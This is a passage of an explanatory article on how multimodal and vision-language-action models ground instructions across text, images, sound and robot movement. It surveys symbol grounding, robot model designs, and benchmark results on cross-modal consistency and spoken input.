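# How AI systems ground language instructions in vision, audio and action

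## What does it mean to ground an instruction, and how does one model handle text, images, sound and movement?

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, grounding means linking words to the things, events and actions they refer to. Grounding an instruction means making those links in the current situation. To obey "put the red cup in the sink", a household robot's software must identify one object on the counter as the red cup and one basin as the sink. It must also interpret "put in" as describing a result, in which the cup rests inside the basin and the gripper has released it. Each of these links can fail separately. A robot might find the sink but take the red bowl, or find both the cup and the sink but set the cup down on the draining board.

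A person can type this instruction, say it aloud, or hold up a photograph of the cup in the sink. These forms are called modalities, and they include text, images, sound, video and, for a robot, sensor readings and movement. A multimodal model takes in more than one modality, and developers usually build it around a language model. An omni model handles text, images and audio in one network. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Experiments have to test whether an instruction has the same meaning for such systems in every form, and whether systems that answer correctly in words also move correctly.

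The instruction, the evidence about the world, and the response each have a modality. People often talk about "multimodal understanding" without distinguishing the three.

| Situation | Instruction | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone types "put the red cup in the sink" to a robot | text | camera images, joint positions | movement |
| Someone says the same sentence aloud | speech | camera images, joint positions | movement |
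| Someone shows the robot a photograph of the cup in the sink | image | camera images, joint positions | movement |
| Someone types "is the tap running?" and attaches a recording | text | sound | text |

Products under development already do what the second row of the table describes. *Project Go-Big*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a robot that responds to "Walk to the kitchen table" by using camera images to find its way there. In that case the sound is the instruction, while in the last row it is the evidence. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, because transcribing a sentence is a different skill from telling running water from frying onions. An experimenter who replaces a typed question about a picture with a spoken question about a recording changes two things at once and cannot tell which one altered the answer.

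### The symbol grounding problem and a working definition

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the classic statement of the difficulty, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could have meaning for the system itself, when their meaning seems to come from the people who interpret them. He compared the computer to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown signs. Codebreakers sometimes manage something similar, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought purely symbolic AI had to learn a first language this way, which he considered impossible.

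Harnad argued that finding the right way to connect symbols to the world is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He was answering a common reply that symbols get their meaning once someone makes that connection. He sketched two layers of representation beneath the words. "Iconic" representations are analog copies of what reaches the senses, and they are enough to judge whether two things look alike. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything else. Names attach to the categories, and descriptions combine the names. In this scheme, "cup" is grounded in a learned detector for what cups share and bowls lack, and "red cup" gets its grounding from "red" and "cup". Harnad considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors, which is roughly what image encoders do now.

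A modern model that does this may still not solve his problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) restates his demand as one for intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on how outside agents interpret the system. Good behaviour alone can't establish that a system has such meaning. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) applies this objection to robots that communicate successfully, because their programmers set the standard of success from outside. It adds that a model of a process need not reproduce it, just as a model of lactation produces no milk. But the same paper lists, as a separate problem, finding the settings under which a system's behaviour links words to types of object. Experiments on robots and multimodal models can make progress on this practical problem while the philosophical one remains open.

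For practical purposes, a system grounds an instruction consistently if changing only the modality leaves its chosen goal unchanged. The goal is the state of the world that the behaviour is meant to bring about, such as a particular cup being in a particular sink. The path of the arm may vary between attempts.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, use a version of this idea that a computer can score. They present an item $i$ once as audio and once as an image, with the same question and the same four answer choices, and record

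$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i^{(a)} \neq \hat{y}_i^{(v)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}_i^{(a)}$ is the model's answer to the audio version and $\hat{y}_i^{(v)}$ its answer to the image. A model that gives the same answer to the same content whatever its modality has cross-modal consistency.

A system can be consistent without being correct. If a robot's owner asks for the red cup and it fetches the blue one every time, however the request is phrased or delivered, the robot is perfectly consistent. Two random guesses among four options agree a quarter of the time, so an agreement rate means little without the accuracy. Consistency is harder to measure in a robot than in a model that answers multiple-choice questions, because an observer has to infer the robot's goal from where its gripper goes. A robot that grasps the red cup and then drops it has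 probably chosen the right goal but failed to carry it out.

A model can have legitimate reasons to treat the same instruction differently across modalities. A speaker who stresses "*red* cup" is probably correcting a mistake, and an alarmed voice may mean that the cup is about to fall. A transcript has neither cue, so a model that responds differently to the recording may be using the extra information. Pictures also carry information that text lacks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, points out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, and that the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt is hard to put into words. But a photograph can also include incidental details without marking them as such, such as a sponge beside the cup in the sink or the cup's handle pointing left.

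A change of goal therefore counts against a model only if both versions of the instruction carried the same information relevant to that goal. An experimenter can come close to this with flat synthetic speech or a photograph of printed words, but people seldom produce such inputs.

### How images and sound enter a language model

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Encoders turn other inputs into the same kind of vector. The image encoder produces a series of vectors, each based mostly on one region of the camera picture, and the audio encoder does the same for short stretches of sound. The text, image and audio vectors then all pass through the backbone, the language-model network that the modalities share.

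In the example, the typed word "red", the patch of red pixels on the counter and the recorded syllable "red" all become vectors of equal length in one sequence. Equal length doesn't make them equivalent, and only training can usefully relate the vector for the word to the vectors for the object. Even then, traces of the original input type remain. Using the vector at the position where the answer forms, Cho and Park could tell almost perfectly whether the input had been sound or image.

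The backbone relates these vectors to one another through attention. At each layer, every position computes a score for each position available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes in a mixture of the other positions' contents in those proportions. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the content that $j$ offers, position $i$ receives

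$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

At the position of "cup", useful weights would fall on "red" and on the image regions where the cup stands, so that the resulting vector combines the word with the object and its place. The network learns to score words and image regions this way during training. Because the weights add up to one, the seven words of the instruction share a fixed total with a much larger number of image positions. The words can still receive most of the weight if using them helped the network during training. A large weight shows where information came from, but not whether that information changed the output.

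The model generates text one token at a time. The backbone computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The model might answer the question "where is the red cup?" with "to the left of the sink". Omni models can also produce other modalities, including speech.

### How a language model came to move a robot

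The language models first used in robotics produced only text. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google's SayCan used a language model in April 2022 to break a task, such as cleaning up a spill, into small steps that other software had to turn into movement. Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, could also take in images, but it still produced English commands for a second, smaller model to carry out. As a result, the part that moved the arm gained nothing from the larger model's knowledge.

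RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, removed the intermediary and became the first VLA. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (*RT-2*, 2023) took models already trained on web images and text and trained them further on robot demonstrations, with the movements written as text. They divided each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, so eight whole numbers could express an action: one for whether to stop, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The arm moves a few inches, the model gets a new image with the same prompt, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times per task.

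The demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months, and by Lee's account there were more than 130,000. Brohan and colleagues kept web data in the mix during this training and found that it helped the model generalise. In the best-known trial, the robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. She appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the model used knowledge from the web to choose where to move the can. Brohan and colleagues say that the model's physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data, and that it gained new uses for them. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was slow, issuing one to three commands a second from a data centre.

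Many later VLAs therefore add an action expert, a smaller network that takes the backbone's activations (the vectors inside it) and produces movements directly. π0.7, a current example, has a backbone of about 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. For "put the red cup in the sink", it takes the typed instruction, the robot's joint positions and up to four camera views, each with up to six past frames a second apart. It doesn't take sound, so a spoken instruction would first have to be converted to text, which would lose the tone of voice.

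Inside the backbone, the camera positions attend to one another but not to the text, which comes after them. The vectors for the camera images are therefore the same whether the instruction names the cup or the plate. The text positions do attend to the images, so the model must select the cup either at those positions or in the action expert, which has access to both text and images.

The action expert produces movement steps in chunks of 50, each covering one second on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a new chunk, so if someone moves the cup while the arm is reaching for it, the arm may keep moving towards the old position for around half a second.

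The model produces each chunk by flow matching. During training, the software blends a demonstrated chunk $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_\tau = (1-\tau)\varepsilon + \tau a$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns to predict the direction $a - \varepsilon$ from the noise to the movement, given the images and the instruction. At run time, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions to a usable movement, in five steps for π0.7. This helps when two movements are equally good. For example, an arm reaching for a cup can pass to the left or right of a bottle, but a network that learned the average of the two paths would knock the bottle over. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to one path or the other.

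In training, the whole system has to make the demonstrated actions probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right],$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk, $o_{t-T:t}$ the recent camera images and joint readings, and $C_t$ the context, which includes the instruction. Nothing in this expression requires the model to use $C_t$. If the demonstrations on a certain counter always ended with the cup in the sink, the images alone predict the movement and the words add nothing, which is one way that shortcuts arise. Ai and colleagues also block the corrections that training computes for the action expert from flowing back into the backbone, which learns from a separate task of predicting movements coded as tokens. That makes for more stable learning in the backbone, but it gives no guarantee that the action expert will make use of everything the backbone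 encodes about the cup.

Other designs divide the work differently. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow network handles the goal and passes its internal representations to a fast one, which produces actions 200 times a second. *RobotWorld* (2026) distinguishes VLAs from world–action models, which also predict what the cameras will show next, and from agents that control a robot by reasoning, writing programs and calling tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can specify gripper positions directly, though Williams notes that it pauses for seconds between movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated-housework competition, combines a VLA, which it uses for most tasks, with an agent based on Astra, which it uses for 14.

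In November 2026 Google DeepMind's newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75% of trials, compared with 29% for an earlier baseline, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Both figures measure grounding and dexterity together, because a robot fails a trial whether it goes to the wrong cup or drops the right one.

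## Does the same content get the same answer in text, pictures and sound?

An experimenter can most easily change a question's modality without changing its content by giving the model a picture of the words, in black letters on a white background, instead of the text. To check that the model can read the picture, the experimenter asks it to copy out the words. If the copy is perfect but the model still answers the two versions differently, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

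*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 15 multimodal models, called REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). Each model was given every question as text, as an image, and in a mixed form, such as a picture of an exam question followed by four typed options. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects), ARC (school science), GSM-Symbolic (mathematical word problems) and SOEBench, a new set of 150 puzzles with equations such as "2A + B = 15". The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every form. Each model also transcribed the images in a separate request, and the main scores cover only the questions for which it got every letter and digit right.

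### Three measures of consistency

Let $a_q^{T}$, $a_q^{I}$ and $a_q^{M}$ be a model's answers to question $q$ as text, as an image and in mixed form. Let $c_q$ be the number of forms, from 0 to 3, in which it answers $q$ correctly, and let $N$ be the number of questions. The three measures are

$$\text{render-equivalence rate} = \frac{|\{q : a_q^{T} = a_q^{I} = a_q^{M}\}|}{N},$$

$$\text{cross-modality failure rate} = \frac{|\{q : 1 \le c_q \le 2\}|}{|\{q : c_q \ge 1\}|}, \qquad \text{max modal coverage} = \frac{|\{q : c_q \ge 1\}|}{N}.$$

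The render-equivalence rate is the share of questions that get the same answer in all three forms, whether that answer is right or wrong. The cross-modality failure rate is the share of questions that the model gets wrong in at least one form, out of those it gets right in at least one form. Max modal coverage is the score the model would get if someone chose the best form for each question.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each presented in text, pictures and sound. It gets 80 right in all three forms, 10 right in only one or two, and 10 wrong in all three. For 4 of those last 10, it gives the same wrong answer in all three forms. The render-equivalence rate is (80 + 4)/100, or 84%. The cross-modality failure rate is 10/(80 + 10), or 11.1%, and max modal coverage is 90%.

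Matching wrong answers can make up most of a weak model's render-equivalence rate. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gave matching answers to 20.3% of the GSM-Symbolic problems but solved only 0.7% from images, so nearly all its matching answers were wrong.

### How consistent were the 15 models?

Averaged over the four sets of questions, the render-equivalence rate ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. Even GPT-5-mini had a cross-modality failure rate of 8.7%. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved 85.9% of the GSM-Symbolic problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three, so for about half the problems, whether it got the right answer depended on the form of the question. Size helped little among the larger models. InternVL3 rose from 78.4% to 80.8% between its 14-billion and 78-billion-parameter versions, and Qwen2.5-VL fell from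 84.7% to 83.7% between 32 billion and 72 billion.

Most models did best with text. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% on MMLU with text and 77.0% with images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4% on GSM-Symbolic with text and 50.5% with images. One exception was the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3, which did slightly better with images on all three public tests.

One possible reason for the text advantage is that models saw the public tests as text during training. SOEBench rules this out by using new puzzles, and van Sprang and colleagues conclude from it that models are inherently better with text, but their results show a text advantage in only some models. Nine of the 15 models solved more puzzles from text, and the other six solved more from images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2% from text and 75.2% from images, while the smallest InternVL3 solved 14.0% from text and 33.3% from images.

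Telling a model to transcribe the image before solving the problem helped in some cases and hurt in others. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score on GSM-Symbolic by 9.1 points. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on SOEBench by 10.1 points but lowered its score on MMLU by 3.5. The smallest InternVL3 model's score on SOEBench fell from 33.3% to 9.3%.

REST+ tests how appearance affects answers, using 1,085 MMLU questions, each presented as text and as ten images that vary in font, resolution and colour. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 had the best render-equivalence rate, at 72.1%, and GPT-5-mini had 67.6%. Scores are lower than on REST partly because eleven answers per question have more chances to differ than three.

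Low resolution mainly made the text harder to read. When the resolution dropped from 200 to 50 dots per inch, the share of images that Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed correctly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, and its consistency over all questions fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. Among correctly transcribed questions, the same drop in resolution reduced consistency for nine models, including GPT-5-mini (84.0% to 75.1%), and increased it for six, including Gemma 3 12B (65.7% to 73.0%). This comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions a model can still read at 50 dots per inch may be the easier ones.

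Every model scored higher with at least one of six text colours than with black, and red and yellow helped most often. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 81.9% with black text and 86.8% with red. But each colour appeared on only about 180 questions, so a score near 82% has a standard error of almost three points, and at least one of the six colours would often beat black by chance.

REST also doesn't measure how often models change their answers when a question is reworded in text. Language models sometimes do this, so it is hard to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from modality.

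### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

The models in REST date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with no reasoning. Newer papers repeat the comparison between typed and printed questions on stronger models. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, March 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and six open models. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, November 2026) included Gemini 3.6 Flash and two open models of the same generation.

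| Model | Questions | Text | Image | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU | 92.3% | 90.9% | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 81.3% | 80.1% | Sun and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPQA Diamond (a harder subset) | 82.0% | 77.8% | Lau and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPQA Diamond | 73.9% | 65.6% | Lau and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA Diamond | 76.1% | 66.0% | Lau and colleagues |

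The loss is smaller than in many of the REST models, but it grows with difficulty. The three models that Lau and colleagues tested lost only two to three points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that these models have nearly mastered. On the harder GPQA Diamond, they lost an average of 7.5 points.

### Why would a model that can read a question answer it worse?

Lau and colleagues argue that models read the words in an image correctly but fail to apply the reasoning they use on text. Of Qwen3-VL-8B's 144 wrong answers to printed MATH-500 problems, 133 followed a correct transcription. But most of those errors would probably have happened anyway, because the model also gets about a quarter of the problems wrong as text. Better evidence comes from giving the model its own transcriptions as text. It scored 75.5% on the original text, 70.9% on the images and 76.4% on its transcriptions,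 so the transcriptions contained everything it needed. Lau and colleagues ran this check on four smaller models. Reading errors could still explain part of the loss in the newer models, since graduate science questions are full of formulas.

Sun and colleagues give a more specific explanation: models skip the working when a problem is shown as an image. For most of the models they tested, answers to images were between 8.6 and 85 times shorter than answers to text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems, from text but 30.7% from images. When it transcribed each image in one request and solved the problem in another, it solved 94.8%.

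In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95.1% of the GSM8K problems when both the problem and the task instruction were text, and 94.9% when both were in the image. When the problem was an image and the instruction was text, it solved only 4.5%. A drop that large is very unlikely to come from difficulty reading the image. It shows how much results can depend on which part of the input an experimenter converts.

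Skipped reasoning steps don't explain all of the inconsistency. The REST prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every form, and models were still inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that the length of the answers doesn't account for the gap in their tests. Transcribing first in a separate request lowered GPT-5.2's GSM8K score from 96.5% to 68.2%, so no single fix works for all models, even strong ones.

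The two teams that studied fonts got different results. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could move accuracy by as much as 38 points, with the largest losses from a font that imitates handwriting, although models could transcribe it with few errors. In REST+, most models stayed within two points across three fonts. Those fonts were all fairly conventional, which is a likelier reason for the difference than the one Sun and colleagues suggest, that they measured accuracy while REST measures consistency. REST+ also includes accuracy for each font.

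Printed exam questions are also an unusual kind of image. On pages from scientific articles, all five models that Sun and colleagues tested did better with page images than with text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with text and 77.3% with images. The researchers suspect that the models saw many such pages in training. The size of the gain suggests that the two versions differed in more than modality, and the page's layout may have helped. On Wikipedia pages, GPT-5.2 did slightly better with text.

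### Replacing words with pictures of things

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced individual words in MMLU questions with pictures of what the words refer to. This is closer to showing a robot a photograph of a red cup than a reading test is. The equivalent instruction for a robot would be "put the", then a picture of a red cup, then "in the sink". In one question, pictures replaced words such as "cards", "aces" and "gas tank", and 11 of the 42 models tested answered correctly with the words but not with the pictures.

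Every model lost accuracy, by an average of 19.6 points over 1,516 questions. The losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for an 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 model from 2024. The test also included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. Prompting a model without that training to reason step by step had no reliable effect. Ten times more training compute was associated with a loss only 2.8 points smaller.

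To find the source of the loss, Hua and colleagues added blank white images to the unchanged text. This changed accuracy by no more than a point. Replacing the same words with images of the printed words reduced accuracy much less than replacing them with pictures. Most of the difficulty therefore came from recognising what the pictures showed and fitting it into the sentence.

Some of the pictures were ambiguous. Two people who had to choose the intended word from several options were right about 90% of the time. If the errors were independent, more than a third of questions with four or five pictures would contain at least one picture that a person would misidentify. The researchers had tried to prevent this by keeping only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from captions of the pictures. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, Gemini 3 Flash's loss rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points.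 The ranking of the nine models they retested didn't change, so it is more trustworthy than the exact sizes of the losses.

The gap between a model's accuracy on text and on images in one test may not predict the gap in another. Hua and colleagues compared their results with those from SEAM, a benchmark that presents chess, chemistry, music and graph problems as both symbols and images. Across the eight models in both tests, accuracy was strongly correlated, but the gap had almost no correlation (r = −0.03).

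Van Sprang and colleagues ran their own chess test, with yes-or-no questions such as whether the white bishop can capture a black pawn. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% correctly from a written description of the board and 94.0% from a diagram, but only 61.5% from a photograph. Guessing would give about 50%. A good score on clean diagrams is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret images from a robot's camera.

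### Adding sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to sound. Each of its 10,220 items has a clue in one modality and four possible answers in another, for example a recording of a barking dog and four pictures of animals. The benchmark presents each item in all six combinations of clue and answer modality, using text, sound and vision (images or silent video), which makes 61,320 questions. They cover recognition, space, time, language and general knowledge. The strongest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025.

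| Clue → answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text → vision | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Sound → text | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → sound | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Vision → sound | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Sound → vision | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |

Sound is clearly the weakest modality for Gemini 2.5 Pro in tests by Wang and colleagues, who change the modality of either the clue or the answers while keeping the other fixed. When the answers are visual, changing the clue from text to sound lowers the model's score from 79.8% to 58.9%, a loss of 20.9 points. When the clue is visual, changing the answers from text to sound lowers the score by 27.8 points. The average loss from replacing text with sound is about 24 points, compared with about 16 for replacing vision with sound and 8 for replacing text with vision.

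Accuracy also depends on the direction of the match. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.8 points better at choosing a description for an image than at choosing an image for a description, and Qwen2.5-Omni was almost 17 points better. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the sound of a didgeridoo and picked the right word but not the right picture. VideoLLaMA 2, an older open model, scored 66.8% from vision to text and 26.5%, close to chance, from text to vision. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to training data in which text is usually the output. The number of images may also contribute, because the model has to examine four images when the answers are pictures but only one when they are written. People had a gap of 3.8 points in the same direction.

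The versions of an XModBench item match each other less closely than those in REST. A film's poster, its trailer's soundtrack and a summary of its plot give different evidence about which film it is, so a model could reasonably find one of them harder. Still, people scored above 86% in every direction, so the items were mostly answerable in each form, and ambiguity can't explain a 30-point spread in Gemini's scores.

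Sound here includes speech, music and everyday noises. Models whose audio encoders came from speech recognition, such as Baichuan Omni 1.5, did much worse on environmental sounds than on speech.

### What happens inside the model?

Some researchers look for the cause of inconsistency in the vectors that represent each input. In CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match images with captions, image vectors occupy one region of the vector space and text vectors another, even when an image and its caption have the same content. This separation is called the modality gap, although Hua and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use that term for a difference in accuracy.

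Van Sprang and colleagues tested whether models with more similar representations are more consistent. They took 1,000 labelled photographs and gave open models each photograph, an image of its printed label, and the label as text. At each layer they averaged the vectors for each input and compared the averages by cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T) = \frac{\bar{i}\cdot\bar{t}}{\lVert\bar{i}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{t}\rVert},$$

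which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. A model's score was the share of photographs whose most similar text vector belonged to the correct label, taken at its best layer. Models with higher scores tended to have higher render-equivalence rates on REST.

A high score means that the model arranges its images in roughly the way it arranges its words. The score doesn't directly measure how far apart the regions for images and text are. If every image vector had the same extra component, a photograph of a dog could still be closer to "dog" than to any other label. The correlation is also across different models, and better training could improve both similarity and consistency. This is a serious possibility because REST scores rise with scores on MMMU, a general test of multimodal ability.

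Cho and Park looked inside individual models instead. In their November 2026 experiments, they tested Qwen2.5-Omni and two small omni models from 2026, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5, on XModBench items about space and general knowledge, with either sound or an image as the clue. The newer models were no more consistent than Qwen2.5-Omni. Across the three models, the answers to sound and image differed on 23% to 61% of the knowledge items and 54% to 70% of the spatial ones. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest rate on the knowledge items.

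They took the vector at the position just before the model answers and trained a linear classifier to predict from it which of the four letters the model would choose. The directions this classifier uses form a three-dimensional answer subspace. They then removed that subspace from the vector and trained another classifier on what remained to predict whether the model's answers to sound and image would differ. This worked moderately well, with a balanced accuracy of 66% to 73%, where chance is 50%. Two directions held most of the useful information. Subtracting the constant difference between sound and image vectors barely changed the result, so that difference doesn't explain it.

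Next, they changed the vector during the model's computation to see which directions affect behaviour:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha B\delta,$$

where $h$ is the original vector, the columns of $B$ are the chosen directions, $\delta$ sets where to move within them, and $\alpha$ sets how far, in standard deviations. At 40 standard deviations, moving $h$ within the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers. Moving it equally far along the two directions that predict disagreement changed at most 5%, and random directions did about as much.

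The researchers could also create disagreement on items where sound and image had produced the same answer, by moving the vector within the answer subspace for just one of the two. The answers then differed on 77% to 100% of the items, but on only 5% to 25% when the researchers made the same change for both.

The directions that predict disagreement therefore differ from those that cause it when altered. The predictive directions might track something like difficulty, since a hard item is more likely to get two different answers, and changing a sign of difficulty wouldn't change the answer. Cho and Park acknowledge that they don't know what these directions represent.

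The positive result is less surprising, because the answer subspace is built to hold the model's current choice. Pushing it in one modality therefore comes close to overwriting one of two answers. The push also had to be very large. At five standard deviations or less, changing one modality produced no more disagreement than changing both. The experiment shows one way to make a model give conflicting answers, but not why sound and image lead to different choices in ordinary use. The model may misidentify the sound, or it may recognise the sound but fail to connect it with the question.

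This doesn't refute the correlation in REST, which concerns a different quantity (the average vectors for images and text) and compares models rather than items. But it shows why such a correlation can't establish a cause. To test for one, Van Sprang and colleagues suggest training a model so that its image and text representations become more similar, then checking whether its answers become more consistent.

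Some training experiments come close to testing whether representing text and images more similarly makes a model's answers more consistent. Hua and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B extra training on questions with pictures in place of some words, and its accuracy gap was 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same questions as plain text. Sun and colleagues trained models to reproduce from images the reasoning they had produced from text, and accuracy on images matched or exceeded accuracy on text. Lau and colleagues trained models on printed versions of problems they could solve only as text, and found signs that the models' internal states for images became more like those for text. Paired training can clearly reduce inconsistency between text and images. But it changes how a model recognises images and how long it reasons, as well as how it represents images, so these results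 don't show that greater similarity caused the improvement.

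## What changes when an instruction is spoken?

Speech can be compared more closely with text than pictures can, because a recording of someone reading a sentence contains the same words in the same order. If a robot's owner says "put the red cup in the sink" instead of typing it, the goal stays the same unless the tone of voice changes it.

Software can handle a spoken instruction in two ways. A cascade runs a separate speech recogniser and passes the transcript to a language model. A direct speech model uses an encoder to turn the sound into vectors, which go straight into the backbone without being transcribed. A cascade discards the tone of voice and can pass on misheard words. A direct model can avoid both problems, but only if its backbone uses speech vectors as effectively as text.

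### How much accuracy does speech cost?

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same questions as text and as speech. They chose questions whose answers depend only on the words: exam questions from SpeechMMLU, and reasoning problems from BBH about adjective order, navigation, sports and who is lying.

| Model | Points lost with speech, SpeechMMLU | Points lost with speech, BBH |
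|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 58.8 | about 12.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 |

Qwen2-Audio solved fewer than half of a sample of 300 BBH problems, each with two possible answers, whether they were written or spoken. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss on BBH when the problems were spoken doesn't show that it understands speech well.

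A cascade, in which the model receives a transcript instead of the speech, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on BBH from 59.9% to 67.4% but lowered its score on SpeechMMLU from 70.2% to 59.2%. Given the original text, the model scored 72.7% on BBH and 73.5% on SpeechMMLU.

Most of the loss on BBH came from puzzles such as "Raymond says Jamey lies. Audrie says Raymond lies." Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of these from text and 52.0% from speech, which is close to guessing. The 14-point loss with transcripts on SpeechMMLU seems too large to be explained by recognition errors, since the recogniser got only 3.3% of the words wrong in a check of 200 questions. The layout of the answer options in the transcript may have contributed, but Hsu and colleagues note that their comparison can't separate the two causes. Cascades generally lose less than this on multiple-choice questions. *Minimizing Modality Gap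 from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 4.3 points for one cascade across six sets of such questions.

Some newer models do almost as well from audio as from text on moderately hard tasks. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 from audio and 0.589 from accurate transcripts on a reasoning task, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.477 from audio and 0.561 from transcripts. A model that does equally well on one task may still do worse from audio on harder ones. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni's average loss when questions were spoken grew from 3.1 points on the six general question sets to 19.7 on mathematics.

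### Do direct models work differently from cascades?

A direct model can do better than a cascade with a perfect recogniser only if the sound contains useful information that the transcript lacks. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls this the acoustic surplus:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $I(A;Y)$ is the information that the audio $A$ gives about the right answer $Y$, and $I(T;Y)$ is the information that the transcript $T$ gives. For a question about general knowledge, the surplus is close to zero. For a question about the speaker's mood, it may be large.

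Billa compared direct models with cascades built on the same language model, so that differences in reasoning ability wouldn't distort the result. Ultravox, a direct model built on Llama 3.1, behaved much like its cascade. Their agreement when sorting news stories by topic was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, usually despite a correct transcription. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, scoring 0.54 when judging whether film reviews were positive.

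Cascades held up better in noise. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Billa's strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on tasks that depend only on words, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on the film reviews. Much of this advantage probably comes from Whisper, the recogniser in the cascades, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

In current voice products, neither design is clearly better. *InteractionBench* (2026) tests whether a system keeps track of what has happened in a long spoken conversation. Gemini Live passed 88% of the checks, GPT-Live 85%, a cascade 75% and GPT-Realtime 67%. With about 50 checks per system, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

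### How does a model match speech to words?

A spoken instruction takes up many more positions in the model's input than a typed one. Qwen2-Audio produces 25 vectors per second of audio, so "put the red cup in the sink", which is seven words when typed, might take about 50 vectors when spoken. The backbone has to identify which of those vectors correspond to "cup".

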